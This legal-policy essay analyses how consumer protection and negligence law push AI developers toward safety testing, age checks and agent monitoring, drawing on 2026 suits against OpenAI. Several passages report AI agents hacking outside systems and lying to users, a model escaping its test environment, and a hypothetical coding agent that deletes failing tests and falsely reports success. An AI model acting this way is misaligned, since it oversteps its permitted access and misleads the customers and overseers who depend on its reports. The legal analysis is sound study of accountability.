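### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. State attorneys general enforce the state statutes, and many states let consumers sue as well.

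A regulator sues to stop a practice that affects the public, so it can win a deception case by showing that a claim was likely to mislead people, without finding a particular customer who believed it and was harmed. An unfairness case requires actual or likely injury, but not a named victim. Regulators can therefore avoid having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest issue in the private suits over chatbot deaths. This raises *q*, the chance that a legal claim succeeds.

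The size of the penalty, *D*, depends on who sues. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a judge treated each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges can count violations differently and award less.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away its main way of recovering consumers' money in federal court. A typical first case ends with an order that lasts 20 years, and the company faces large penalties if it violates that order. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for allegedly violating it.

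### From exaggerated claims to rogue agents

The FTC's early AI cases were mostly about ordinary false advertising. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000 and accepted an order that became final in 2025. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the agency said tests on general text showed 53% accuracy. A 2025 order requires the company to have evidence for such claims.

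The Federal Trade Commission has been less willing to penalise a company because customers might misuse its tool. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025, concluding that its complaint had not established a violation.

Companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, drew regulators' attention to children's safety. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test these products for harm to minors and how they enforce age limits. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

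States moved faster. Texas began investigating Character Technologies over children's safety and privacy in December 2024, and in August 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the company misleadingly presented chatbots as mental-health tools. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it marketed a dangerous product to children as harmless entertainment. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own statutes. Also in January 2026, California's attorney general began investigating xAI over sexualised images that people had made with its Grok model without the subjects' consent, and demanded that the company stop. Thirty-five attorneys general then wrote to xAI asking for stronger action. None of these actions appears to have produced a court ruling on whether either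 company broke consumer protection law.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that they falsely described ChatGPT as safe, reliable and adequately tested, and that the chatbot's first-person language falsely suggests human feelings. It also alleges that OpenAI breaches federal children's privacy rules by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and that this breach is an unfair practice under state law. The state also claims negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

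A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The state wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites attacks by OpenAI agents on other organisations' systems, including the July breach. No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

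Florida's request over new models is hard to justify as a remedy for deception, because a company can stop deceiving people by correcting what it tells them. The state would probably have to rely on unfairness or public nuisance to control what OpenAI builds.

In October at least eight more states sued OpenAI, seven of them on the same day. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accuse it of harming children, misleading the public about safety testing and creating agents that hacked other companies and lied to users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and was reviewing its misaligned models. New York and California are leading a separate multistate investigation. New York's subpoena covers advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, health data and internal policies for models, according to ConsumerAffairs'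 *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

The FTC is also examining AI agents. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The last two would help the agency compare what the companies did with what they told the public. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency is looking into possible consumer protection violations.

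Most of these cases still rest on unproven allegations, but coordinated state action can be expensive. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, and to stronger safety measures for children.

### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, replaces some of this uncertainty with specific duties. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. The operator of a companion chatbot must:

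- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct;
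- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027, on its protocols and how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

The law gives developers a clear reason to build crisis routing for all users. It may discourage age checks, however, because the extra duties apply only to users the operator *knows* are minors, and a company that never checks ages may know about fewer of them. The federal children's privacy statute raises a similar problem, because it applies to general-audience services only when they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Florida argues that OpenAI has that knowledge because so many reports have described young children using ChatGPT. If courts accept this kind of general awareness as actual knowledge, ignorance of individual users' ages will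 protect companies much less.

### Two equally risky models

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, release equally dangerous chatbots. Alder's website promises at least four weeks of safety testing for every new model. To beat a competitor, Alder tests its chatbot for a week. Birch also tests for a week but has never said anything about testing.

A regulator can use Alder's website and internal schedule to build a deception case, because the company's safety claim was false and such claims usually matter to customers. The regulator has no such case against Birch, so it is likely to sue Alder first even though both models pose the same risk. Alder would still be the easier target if Birch had done no testing.

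Here are some invented numbers for Alder's choice. Three more weeks of testing would cost $20 million. The promise brings in $10 million of extra profit from cautious customers. If Alder breaks it, there is a 30% chance that Alder loses a deception case, which would cost it $100 million.

| Alder's choice | Extra profit | Cost of testing | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise four weeks and test for one | $10 million | 0 | $30 million | −$20 million |
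| Promise four weeks and keep the promise | $10 million | $20 million | 0 | −$10 million |
| Promise nothing and test for one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alder does best by saying nothing. If the promise were worth $25 million in extra profit, keeping it would leave Alder $5 million ahead and would be the best choice. Deception law therefore supports safety testing when customers will pay enough for it. Without that law, Alder could collect the extra profit and skip the testing, and Birch could copy the promise. The law makes promises more honest but doesn't require companies to make them.

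In economic theory, customers should be suspicious of a company that stays silent about its testing, which would push Birch to disclose its testing too. That works only if customers notice the silence and can compare alternatives, and probably few people choose a chatbot that way.

Companies can also protect themselves by being vague. A promise of four weeks is easy to disprove, but courts often dismiss a phrase like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, a boast that no reasonable customer would rely on. Florida is testing this boundary in its complaint by challenging OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission.

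A company can deceive consumers by leaving information out, if what it does say is a half-truth or its advertisement implies more than it states. Florida, for example, objects to advertisements that present ChatGPT as useful for managing healthcare without mentioning that it makes mistakes. But Birch has said nothing about safety, and the FTC generally treats pure silence as a matter for unfairness law rather than deception law.

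The agency drew this distinction in a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray burning fuel if the driver opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot. The company knew about the danger and for years gave no adequate warning. The FTC found its silence unfair, though not deceptive, because the injuries were severe, farmers couldn't avoid a hazard they didn't understand, and a warning would have cost little. By the same reasoning, the agency could pursue Birch for hiding a serious danger.

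A company's internal practices can also count as unfair. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak computer security that had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment details. A regulator could argue by analogy that releasing a poorly tested model is unfair to the people who use it.

This narrows the gap between Alder and Birch without closing it. The regulator still has to prove likely injury in Birch's case, which is difficult for rare disasters. In a 2016 preliminary ruling involving the medical laboratory LabMD, another appeals court doubted that "likely" could cover low-probability harm. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore not count as likely to injure anyone. In 2018 the court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had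 to do. An order requiring Birch to "test adequately" could fail for the same reason.

If a statute required every developer to publish its testing, Birch could no longer benefit from staying silent. It would have to disclose its single week of testing, and lying about it would be illegal, but it could comply without changing anything. Disclosure improves safety only if customers, insurers or regulators act on it, or if the statute also sets a minimum standard. SB 243 combines disclosure with some minimum standard by requiring operators to have a crisis protocol and publish it. Newer statutes on the most capable models, which the next section covers, require developers to publish safety plans.

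A disclosure rule also has to be specific. If the statute requires only "a description of safety testing", Birch can comply with a paragraph too vague to be false. A requirement to list the tests, their duration and their results would give a regulator specific claims to check.

### Safety frameworks, model reports and benchmark scores

Many developers publish safety frameworks that explain which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The best precedent for enforcing these frameworks as statements to consumers is the FTC's treatment of privacy policies, which it has held companies to as promises for decades, although hardly anyone reads them. The FTC could also treat a framework as a promise if it says the company *will* run a certain test before release.

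Frameworks present more obstacles, though. Companies often write them for governments and researchers, say only what they intend to do, and reserve the right to make changes. A regulator must also show that the broken promise was material to consumers. Florida's complaint describes a public pledge to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, and alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. This may be a serious broken promise, but it probably wouldn't have mattered to a student choosing a homework assistant.

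Florida has an easier argument about testing before release. It alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, and that employees saw the company treat its Preparedness Framework as an afterthought. The state uses these allegations to support a broader claim that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as adequately tested. Because Florida does not list the breach of the framework as a separate deception, it does not have to prove that ordinary users had read the framework.

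Industry pledges could give the FTC more company statements to enforce. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House a day before news of the FTC's investigation. If a company tells customers that it follows such an accord and then doesn't, the FTC has a fairly ordinary deception case against it.

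Model reports, which describe a system's abilities and known faults, can help or hurt a developer. A candid warning makes it harder to argue that the company hid the problem, although a paragraph in a long technical document probably won't correct a misleading advertisement. The warning can also be used to show that the company knew of the problem. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger for years. A company whose lawyers read that complaint might publish less about its next model. Required disclosures would reduce this effect, since the company could then be penalized for withholding the warning.

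Consumer protection law is easiest to enforce against benchmark claims because they contain numbers. The FTC brought a case against Workado, and in 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patient records. Pieces had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures. An accurate score can also mislead, for example if a developer trained the model on the test questions and presents the result as evidence of how the model will perform at work.

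### False statements by the model

Language models often make false statements, and the FTC does not need to prove that anyone intended them. To decide whether a false statement counts as deception by the developer, it is more workable to ask whether customers would reasonably take it as coming from the company, and whether it concerns something they are buying. If every error counted, a wrong historical date would violate Section 5.

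A company's customer-service chatbot is the clearest case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of a consumer protection statute, but the reasoning applies to both because when a company lets software answer questions about its prices, the answers are the company's own statements to its customers.

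General-purpose chatbots also make claims about themselves. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told one user it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans for suicide, and then did not do so. If so, it made a false statement about the product's safeguards. The state also alleges that ChatGPT convinced a man he had made a great mathematical discovery and told him he needed a paid subscription to develop it further, which he then bought. A salesperson who did this would have deceived the customer, and there is little reason to treat the seller differently because it used a model.

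Florida's objection to first-person language is weaker. Few adults who know they are using ChatGPT are misled when it writes "I can help with that," but a lonely 12-year-old may well be misled about what a chatbot is when it claims to love them. A court can treat the two cases differently because the test is whether a reasonable member of the audience would be misled.

Some alignment-relevant harms fit the same test. If a coding agent tells a paying customer that all the tests passed when it had deleted the ones that failed, it has made a false statement about work the customer paid for. A regulator would probably find it easier to challenge the developer's advertisements than the report itself, especially if the developer had measured how often the agent cheats and still called it reliable. If the same agent lied to the developer's own engineers during internal deployment, it would not have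 misled any consumer.

### Consumer protection and the five safeguards

| Safeguard | Reason to buy it under consumer protection law |
|---|---|
| Filter for near-verbatim text | Almost none, unless the developer advertises that its outputs are original. |
| Removal of duplicated training data | Almost none, unless the developer makes claims about what its models memorize. |
| Age checks with crisis routing | Strong. State suits focus on minors, and SB 243 requires crisis referrals. Rules that depend on knowing a user's age weaken the case for age checks. |
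| Hazard evaluations before release | Strong for a developer that makes specific safety claims, because it needs evidence for them. Weaker for one that says little. |
| Monitoring of internally deployed agents | Weak to moderate. Regulators are investigating agents that hacked outside systems, but they still have to connect the agents to a misleading claim or an injury to consumers. |

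## Negligence: hazard evaluations and reasonable care

A developer that has sold nothing and misled no one can still be liable for negligence. Negligence gives companies a more direct reason to run hazard evaluations than any other doctrine does, because liability depends mainly on whether the company took reasonable care. But the duty of care covers only some kinds of injury, and an injured person may struggle to prove that better testing would have helped.

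### Duty, breach, causation and injury

Suppose a hacker uses a company's model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The patient's family must prove that the company owed a duty of care to people such an attack might endanger, that it breached that duty, for example by releasing the model without testing its hacking ability, and that the breach caused the death. The death is clearly an injury the law recognises.

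Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, including people who have no contract with it.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sunk. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Hand compared the burden of doing so, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

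*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between what a precaution costs and how much expected loss it prevents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's new model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that does $1 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $20 million. Evaluating the model's hacking ability would cost $4 million, including the delay and the average cost of fixing what the evaluation finds. The evaluation would detect the danger 60% of the time, and the fix would work 75% of those times. Together they would remove 45% of the risk and prevent $9 million of expected loss, so a reasonable developer would run the evaluation. The evaluation would prevent nothing if the developer ignored the results, so a jury should also consider what the developer did afterwards.

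The 2% is the least certain number in this calculation because there are few past attacks to estimate it from. If one expert puts the probability at 0.1%, the evaluation prevents only $450,000 of expected loss and is not worth its cost. If another puts it at 5%, the evaluation prevents $22.5 million. The break-even point is about 0.9%. A developer that finds both experts equally credible should use the average, 2.55%, and run the test, which would prevent about $11.5 million of expected loss. When the potential loss is this large, a developer can justify skipping the test only if it is quite confident that the risk is tiny.

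The evaluation would also help show which expert was right, a benefit the formula leaves out.

When the probability of a harm is unknown, the defendant tends to benefit in court, because the plaintiff must show that the risk justified the precaution and the best evidence might have come from a test the company never ran. Courts limit this advantage by asking what the company should have known as well as what it did know. A developer can't excuse its ignorance of a danger that a careful competitor would have looked for.

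### Testing, release, monitoring and security

Jurors in a negligence case can judge a company's decisions as well as its product's design, so plaintiffs describe those decisions in their complaints. According to Ramakrishnan, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. In the case over the killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, her estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing OpenAI had cut the testing short.

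Jurors can also compare ways of releasing a model. Suppose a model is useful for both defending and attacking computer networks. The developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or verify customers' identities and give full access only to those it trusts. It could also release the model in stages, starting with a few security firms. The reasonable choice is whichever approach reduces the danger most relative to its burden, even if that means leaving the model unchanged.

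Monitoring raises questions about the whole company's conduct. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user's conversation with one chatbot suggests she is suicidal. A week later she asks another of the company's chatbots about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second chatbot had no access to the earlier conversation, so its answer may look reasonable on its own, but a jury can still ask whether the company should have shared the warning sign between its systems.

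The closest precedent for securing model weights is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the widow of a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks sued over security at the laboratories that had handled the anthrax. Florida's Supreme Court held that such a laboratory has a duty to guard against theft and criminal misuse. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would be in a similar position if a thief copied the weights.

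Negligence also covers accidents during development. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable. Two years later, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, which makes it harder for any developer to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

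The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying negligence can't hold a company responsible for AI behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because they ask only whether the company omitted some precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release a model can itself be careless, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). In that case Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

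Ramakrishnan has the better reading of the law, although judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether an entire activity is worth its risks. Developers don't seem to be relying on Weil's argument. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions. A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

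### Industry custom and company policies

A jury that knows little about AI development can start by asking what other companies do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If four leading developers test their models for help with biological weapons and a fifth does not, the fifth will have trouble justifying the omission.

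Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that led others to take shelter. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the tug owners liable, because radios were cheap and available and a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

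The decision matters for AI because so few companies build the most capable models. If none of them monitored its internal agents properly, a plaintiff could still argue that all of them were careless, but she would need evidence that adequate monitoring was available at a reasonable cost. That is harder to show for a new kind of software than it was for a radio, though one company's adoption of the safeguard can provide much of the proof.

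A company's own policies can also count against it. If a developer's rules require two weeks of testing but it tests for only two days, the rules show that it recognised the danger and thought the longer test was feasible. Courts usually treat such rules as evidence rather than as the legal standard, partly because a company shouldn't be worse off for aiming higher than the law requires. Even so, a developer has a reason to keep its internal rules vague, as it does with its public promises, because specific ones can be used against it.

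### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it harder for developers to avoid having written rules. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from theft of unreleased weights, and follow it;
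- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and any role played by outside evaluators;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

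A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Only the state can enforce either statute, so an injured person can't sue simply because a developer broke one.

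A victim may be able to use a developer's violation of SB 53 in a negligence case. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California law presumes carelessness in such cases, but the defendant can rebut the presumption. Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testing for biological risks, the company skips it, and an attacker uses the model to poison hundreds of people. The developer has violated SB 53 by breaking its framework, and the victims have suffered the kind of harm the statute addresses.

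The presumption is less likely to help the family of one suicidal user, because the statute is about catastrophes. The family could still present the framework as ordinary evidence of what the company knew and thought feasible.

A developer that complies with both statutes can still be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has said otherwise. SB 53's findings support this view, since they treat public safety as depending partly on developers "taking due care".

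Neither statute specifies how much testing is enough, and a developer can write an undemanding framework and follow it perfectly. But because all large developers must publish their frameworks, a plaintiff's lawyer can compare them and show the jury that a defendant promised less than its competitors. The statutes may therefore influence the standard of care mainly by making industry custom visible.

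### Injuries outside the duty of care

The broad duty to avoid physical harm doesn't extend to every other kind of loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. New York's highest court held that the lender couldn't recover for negligence because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

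Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice can't sue the trader for carelessness. Under existing law, a developer whose sales agent defrauds a stranger is in much the same position as the trader.

The rules on emotional harm are also narrow. Courts let some people recover damages if they were in physical danger or saw a close relative killed. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages her in sexual conversation fits neither description. In 2011, a New Jersey court refused to compensate vegetarians after a restaurant mistakenly served them meat.

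Hacking can fall into the same gap. Suppose an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging or deleting anything, and the company spends a large sum investigating. Ramakrishnan thinks tort law currently offers the company no redress, even though a person who did the same thing might violate a federal computer-crime statute.

Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it. The duty would cover the fraudulent sales agent, but the developer would be liable only if it had been careless, for example by failing to test whether the agent lies to customers. A general duty to avoid financial or emotional harm would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, some users described their distress as grief, but few people would want a court to award damages for that, and Ramakrishnan's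 duty would not cover it.

Ramakrishnan offers several arguments for this duty. Leading developers promised governments that they would guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Developers also have a closer connection to an agent's fraud than a coding teacher has to a student's, because they made the agent and its tendencies.

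The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let victims of an employee's fraud sue the investment bank that had employed him, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. By analogy, a developer whose tests showed that its agent deceived customers would have a duty to act. The analogy is weaker for a developer that never tested the agent, unless courts hold that it should have known about the deception.

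The argument from promises is less convincing, as Ramakrishnan partly concedes, because the fraud victim probably never heard of the promises. Judges would also have to overcome their long-standing worry that liability for financial loss has no natural limit. The proposal's main attraction is that it sets a limit by borrowing definitions from fraud and other established wrongs.

### Inferring carelessness from what a model did

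Even when a duty clearly exists, proving that a developer breached it can be expensive. The plaintiff may need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done, and many of the people who know have worked for AI companies. Ramakrishnan notes that these experts may still own shares in their former employers or depend on them for access to models.

Ramakrishnan's other proposal would help with this problem by letting a plaintiff take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaves in an egregiously flawed way. Courts already do something similar under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets jurors infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't ordinarily happen without it.

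Courts could define a "behavioural malfunction" as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear safety expectation. A chatbot would meet this definition if it told a psychotic man that his mother was plotting to kill him, but not if it suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Once a malfunction is shown, a milder rule would allow jurors to infer that the developer was careless, without requiring them to. A stronger rule would require the developer to prove that it was careful.

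One difficulty is that even a well-tested chatbot will produce some terrible responses if people use it enough. If it has a billion conversations and fails badly in one out of ten million, it will produce 100 of them. A single terrible response is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a single failure would be for a product that people use less often. This is a good reason to prefer the milder version and let the developer answer with its failure rates and test results. The rule could also encourage testing, because a developer without this data would have little to offer in its defense.

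Another objection is that the rule would discourage plaintiffs from investigating how companies work, and such investigations can benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that it would be unfair to make an injured person bear the burden of informing the public. Plaintiffs would still have a reason to look for misconduct, since proving recklessness can bring punitive damages.

### A professional standard

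Ramakrishnan cites two law professors, Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, who have suggested judging AI developers by a professional standard like the one for doctors. In a malpractice case, courts usually ask whether the doctor followed accepted medical practice, so custom counts for much more than it did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

This has advantages in a field where experts disagree about the best methods. Jurors would not have to choose between competing theories of how to test a model, and developers would know what to aim for. Sharma goes further and proposes licensing AI engineers, who would develop technical standards together. An engineer who refused to approve a rushed release could then cite a professional obligation as well as her own judgement.

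But medicine has had a long time to develop accepted practices, and doctors work for thousands of employers. If the engineers who set the standard worked mostly for a few competing AI companies, they might accept whatever those companies already did. A standard based on custom could also excuse everyone for neglecting a new danger, such as misbehaviour by internal agents. Until an independent body can set demanding standards, ordinary reasonable care seems safer for the public.

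*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government set such standards. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify that they met a heightened standard of care, which would protect them from tort liability when customers misused their models. That protection is valuable only if courts would otherwise hold developers liable for misuse, which is far from settled.

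### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most victims and on which gun and ammunition to use (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her claims include negligence, gross negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. She also alleges that the company failed to flag the conversations for human review (News4Jax, *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack*, 2026).

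OpenAI has denied wrongdoing. In September it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responded that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

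Whether the shooting was foreseeable depends on how specifically a court asks the question. OpenAI may well not have foreseen this man's attack on this campus, but it could surely foresee that some users would try to plan violence. Joshi takes the broader view, saying in a statement that the company "knew this would happen", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

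Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' own public warnings about misuse make that defence harder to argue. But they also note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, on public policy grounds.

Joshi's case depends only partly on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, though a Florida appeals court declined to adopt a similar rule in 1991. But Joshi also complains about what ChatGPT told the gunman, and if those answers increased the danger, OpenAI did more than fail to warn.

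The anthrax case could help her because Florida's highest court decided it, and federal judges follow that court on questions of Florida law. But anthrax is extraordinarily dangerous and hard to obtain, whereas much information about guns is legal and easy to find. Courts have generally held that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have driving licences, even though some buyers will drive badly. A judge might see a general-purpose chatbot the same way.

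A court could avoid both extremes by limiting the duty to cases with strong warning signs. The duty would not arise from a single question about how a gun works, but it would arise from questions about ammunition, when a campus is crowded and how many deaths attract national attention, especially if one user asked them all. Ramakrishnan suggests a similar approach to suicide, in which courts might set a high bar but still hear claims that readily available monitoring would have detected a user's distress. Such a rule would encourage developers to look for patterns across conversations and have people review the worst ones, without making developers liable for every crime that a chatbot's information might assist.

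Other cases may test these arguments. A survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

### Would more testing have prevented the injury?

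A plaintiff who proves that a developer tested too little must also prove that the inadequate testing caused the harm. That means showing that better testing would have revealed the dangerous tendency, that the company would have acted on it, that the fix would have worked in the conversation at issue, and that the user would not have come to the same harm some other way. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 41%, and the plaintiff would lose under a strict reading of the more-likely-than-not standard.

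Courts have often relaxed this requirement, especially when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors had prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that jurors may infer that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it raised the risk of that kind of accident.

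Some courts have gone further. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had gone missing hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court still held the shipowner liable. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths.

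By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a standard test of whether its chatbot encourages suicide would be in a weak position if the chatbot then encouraged a user's suicide. The test exists to prevent that harm, and the missing results are the company's fault. The inference would be weaker if the company had skipped an unrelated test, such as one for hacking ability.

Even under these rules, a judge may doubt that a chatbot caused the harm when the user was already seriously ill, or when a gunman could have found the same information elsewhere. Judges also have some discretion over whether to relax the standard, so developers can't predict when they will do it. But developers can expect obvious carelessness both to prove the breach and to make judges more willing to accept thin evidence of causation. This gives them a particularly strong reason to run established tests for well-known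 dangers, but less reason to search for new dangers.

### Negligence and the five safeguards

| Safeguard | Reason to buy it under negligence law |
|---|---|
| Filter for near-verbatim text | Almost none, because copying text rarely injures anyone physically. |
| Removal of duplicated training data | Almost none, for the same reason. |
| Age checks with crisis routing | Strong. Suicide and violence are foreseeable physical harms, and a developer that lacks safeguards its competitors use will look careless. |
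| Hazard evaluations before release | Strong for known dangers, if the developer acts on the results. Weaker for dangers that other developers do not yet test for. |
| Monitoring of internally deployed agents | Moderate to strong where an agent could injure people or damage property, even though nobody has bought it. Weak where the likely loss is purely financial, unless courts widen the duty of care. |

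## Where damages give weak or perverse incentives

A plaintiff who wins a negligence or product liability case usually gets money, and developers take care partly to avoid paying it. That motive weakens when the possible damages exceed the company's assets, because the company can't lose more than it has. It can also discourage a company from running safety tests, since the results may help a plaintiff win.

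### Harm larger than the company can pay

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes. A basic one costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

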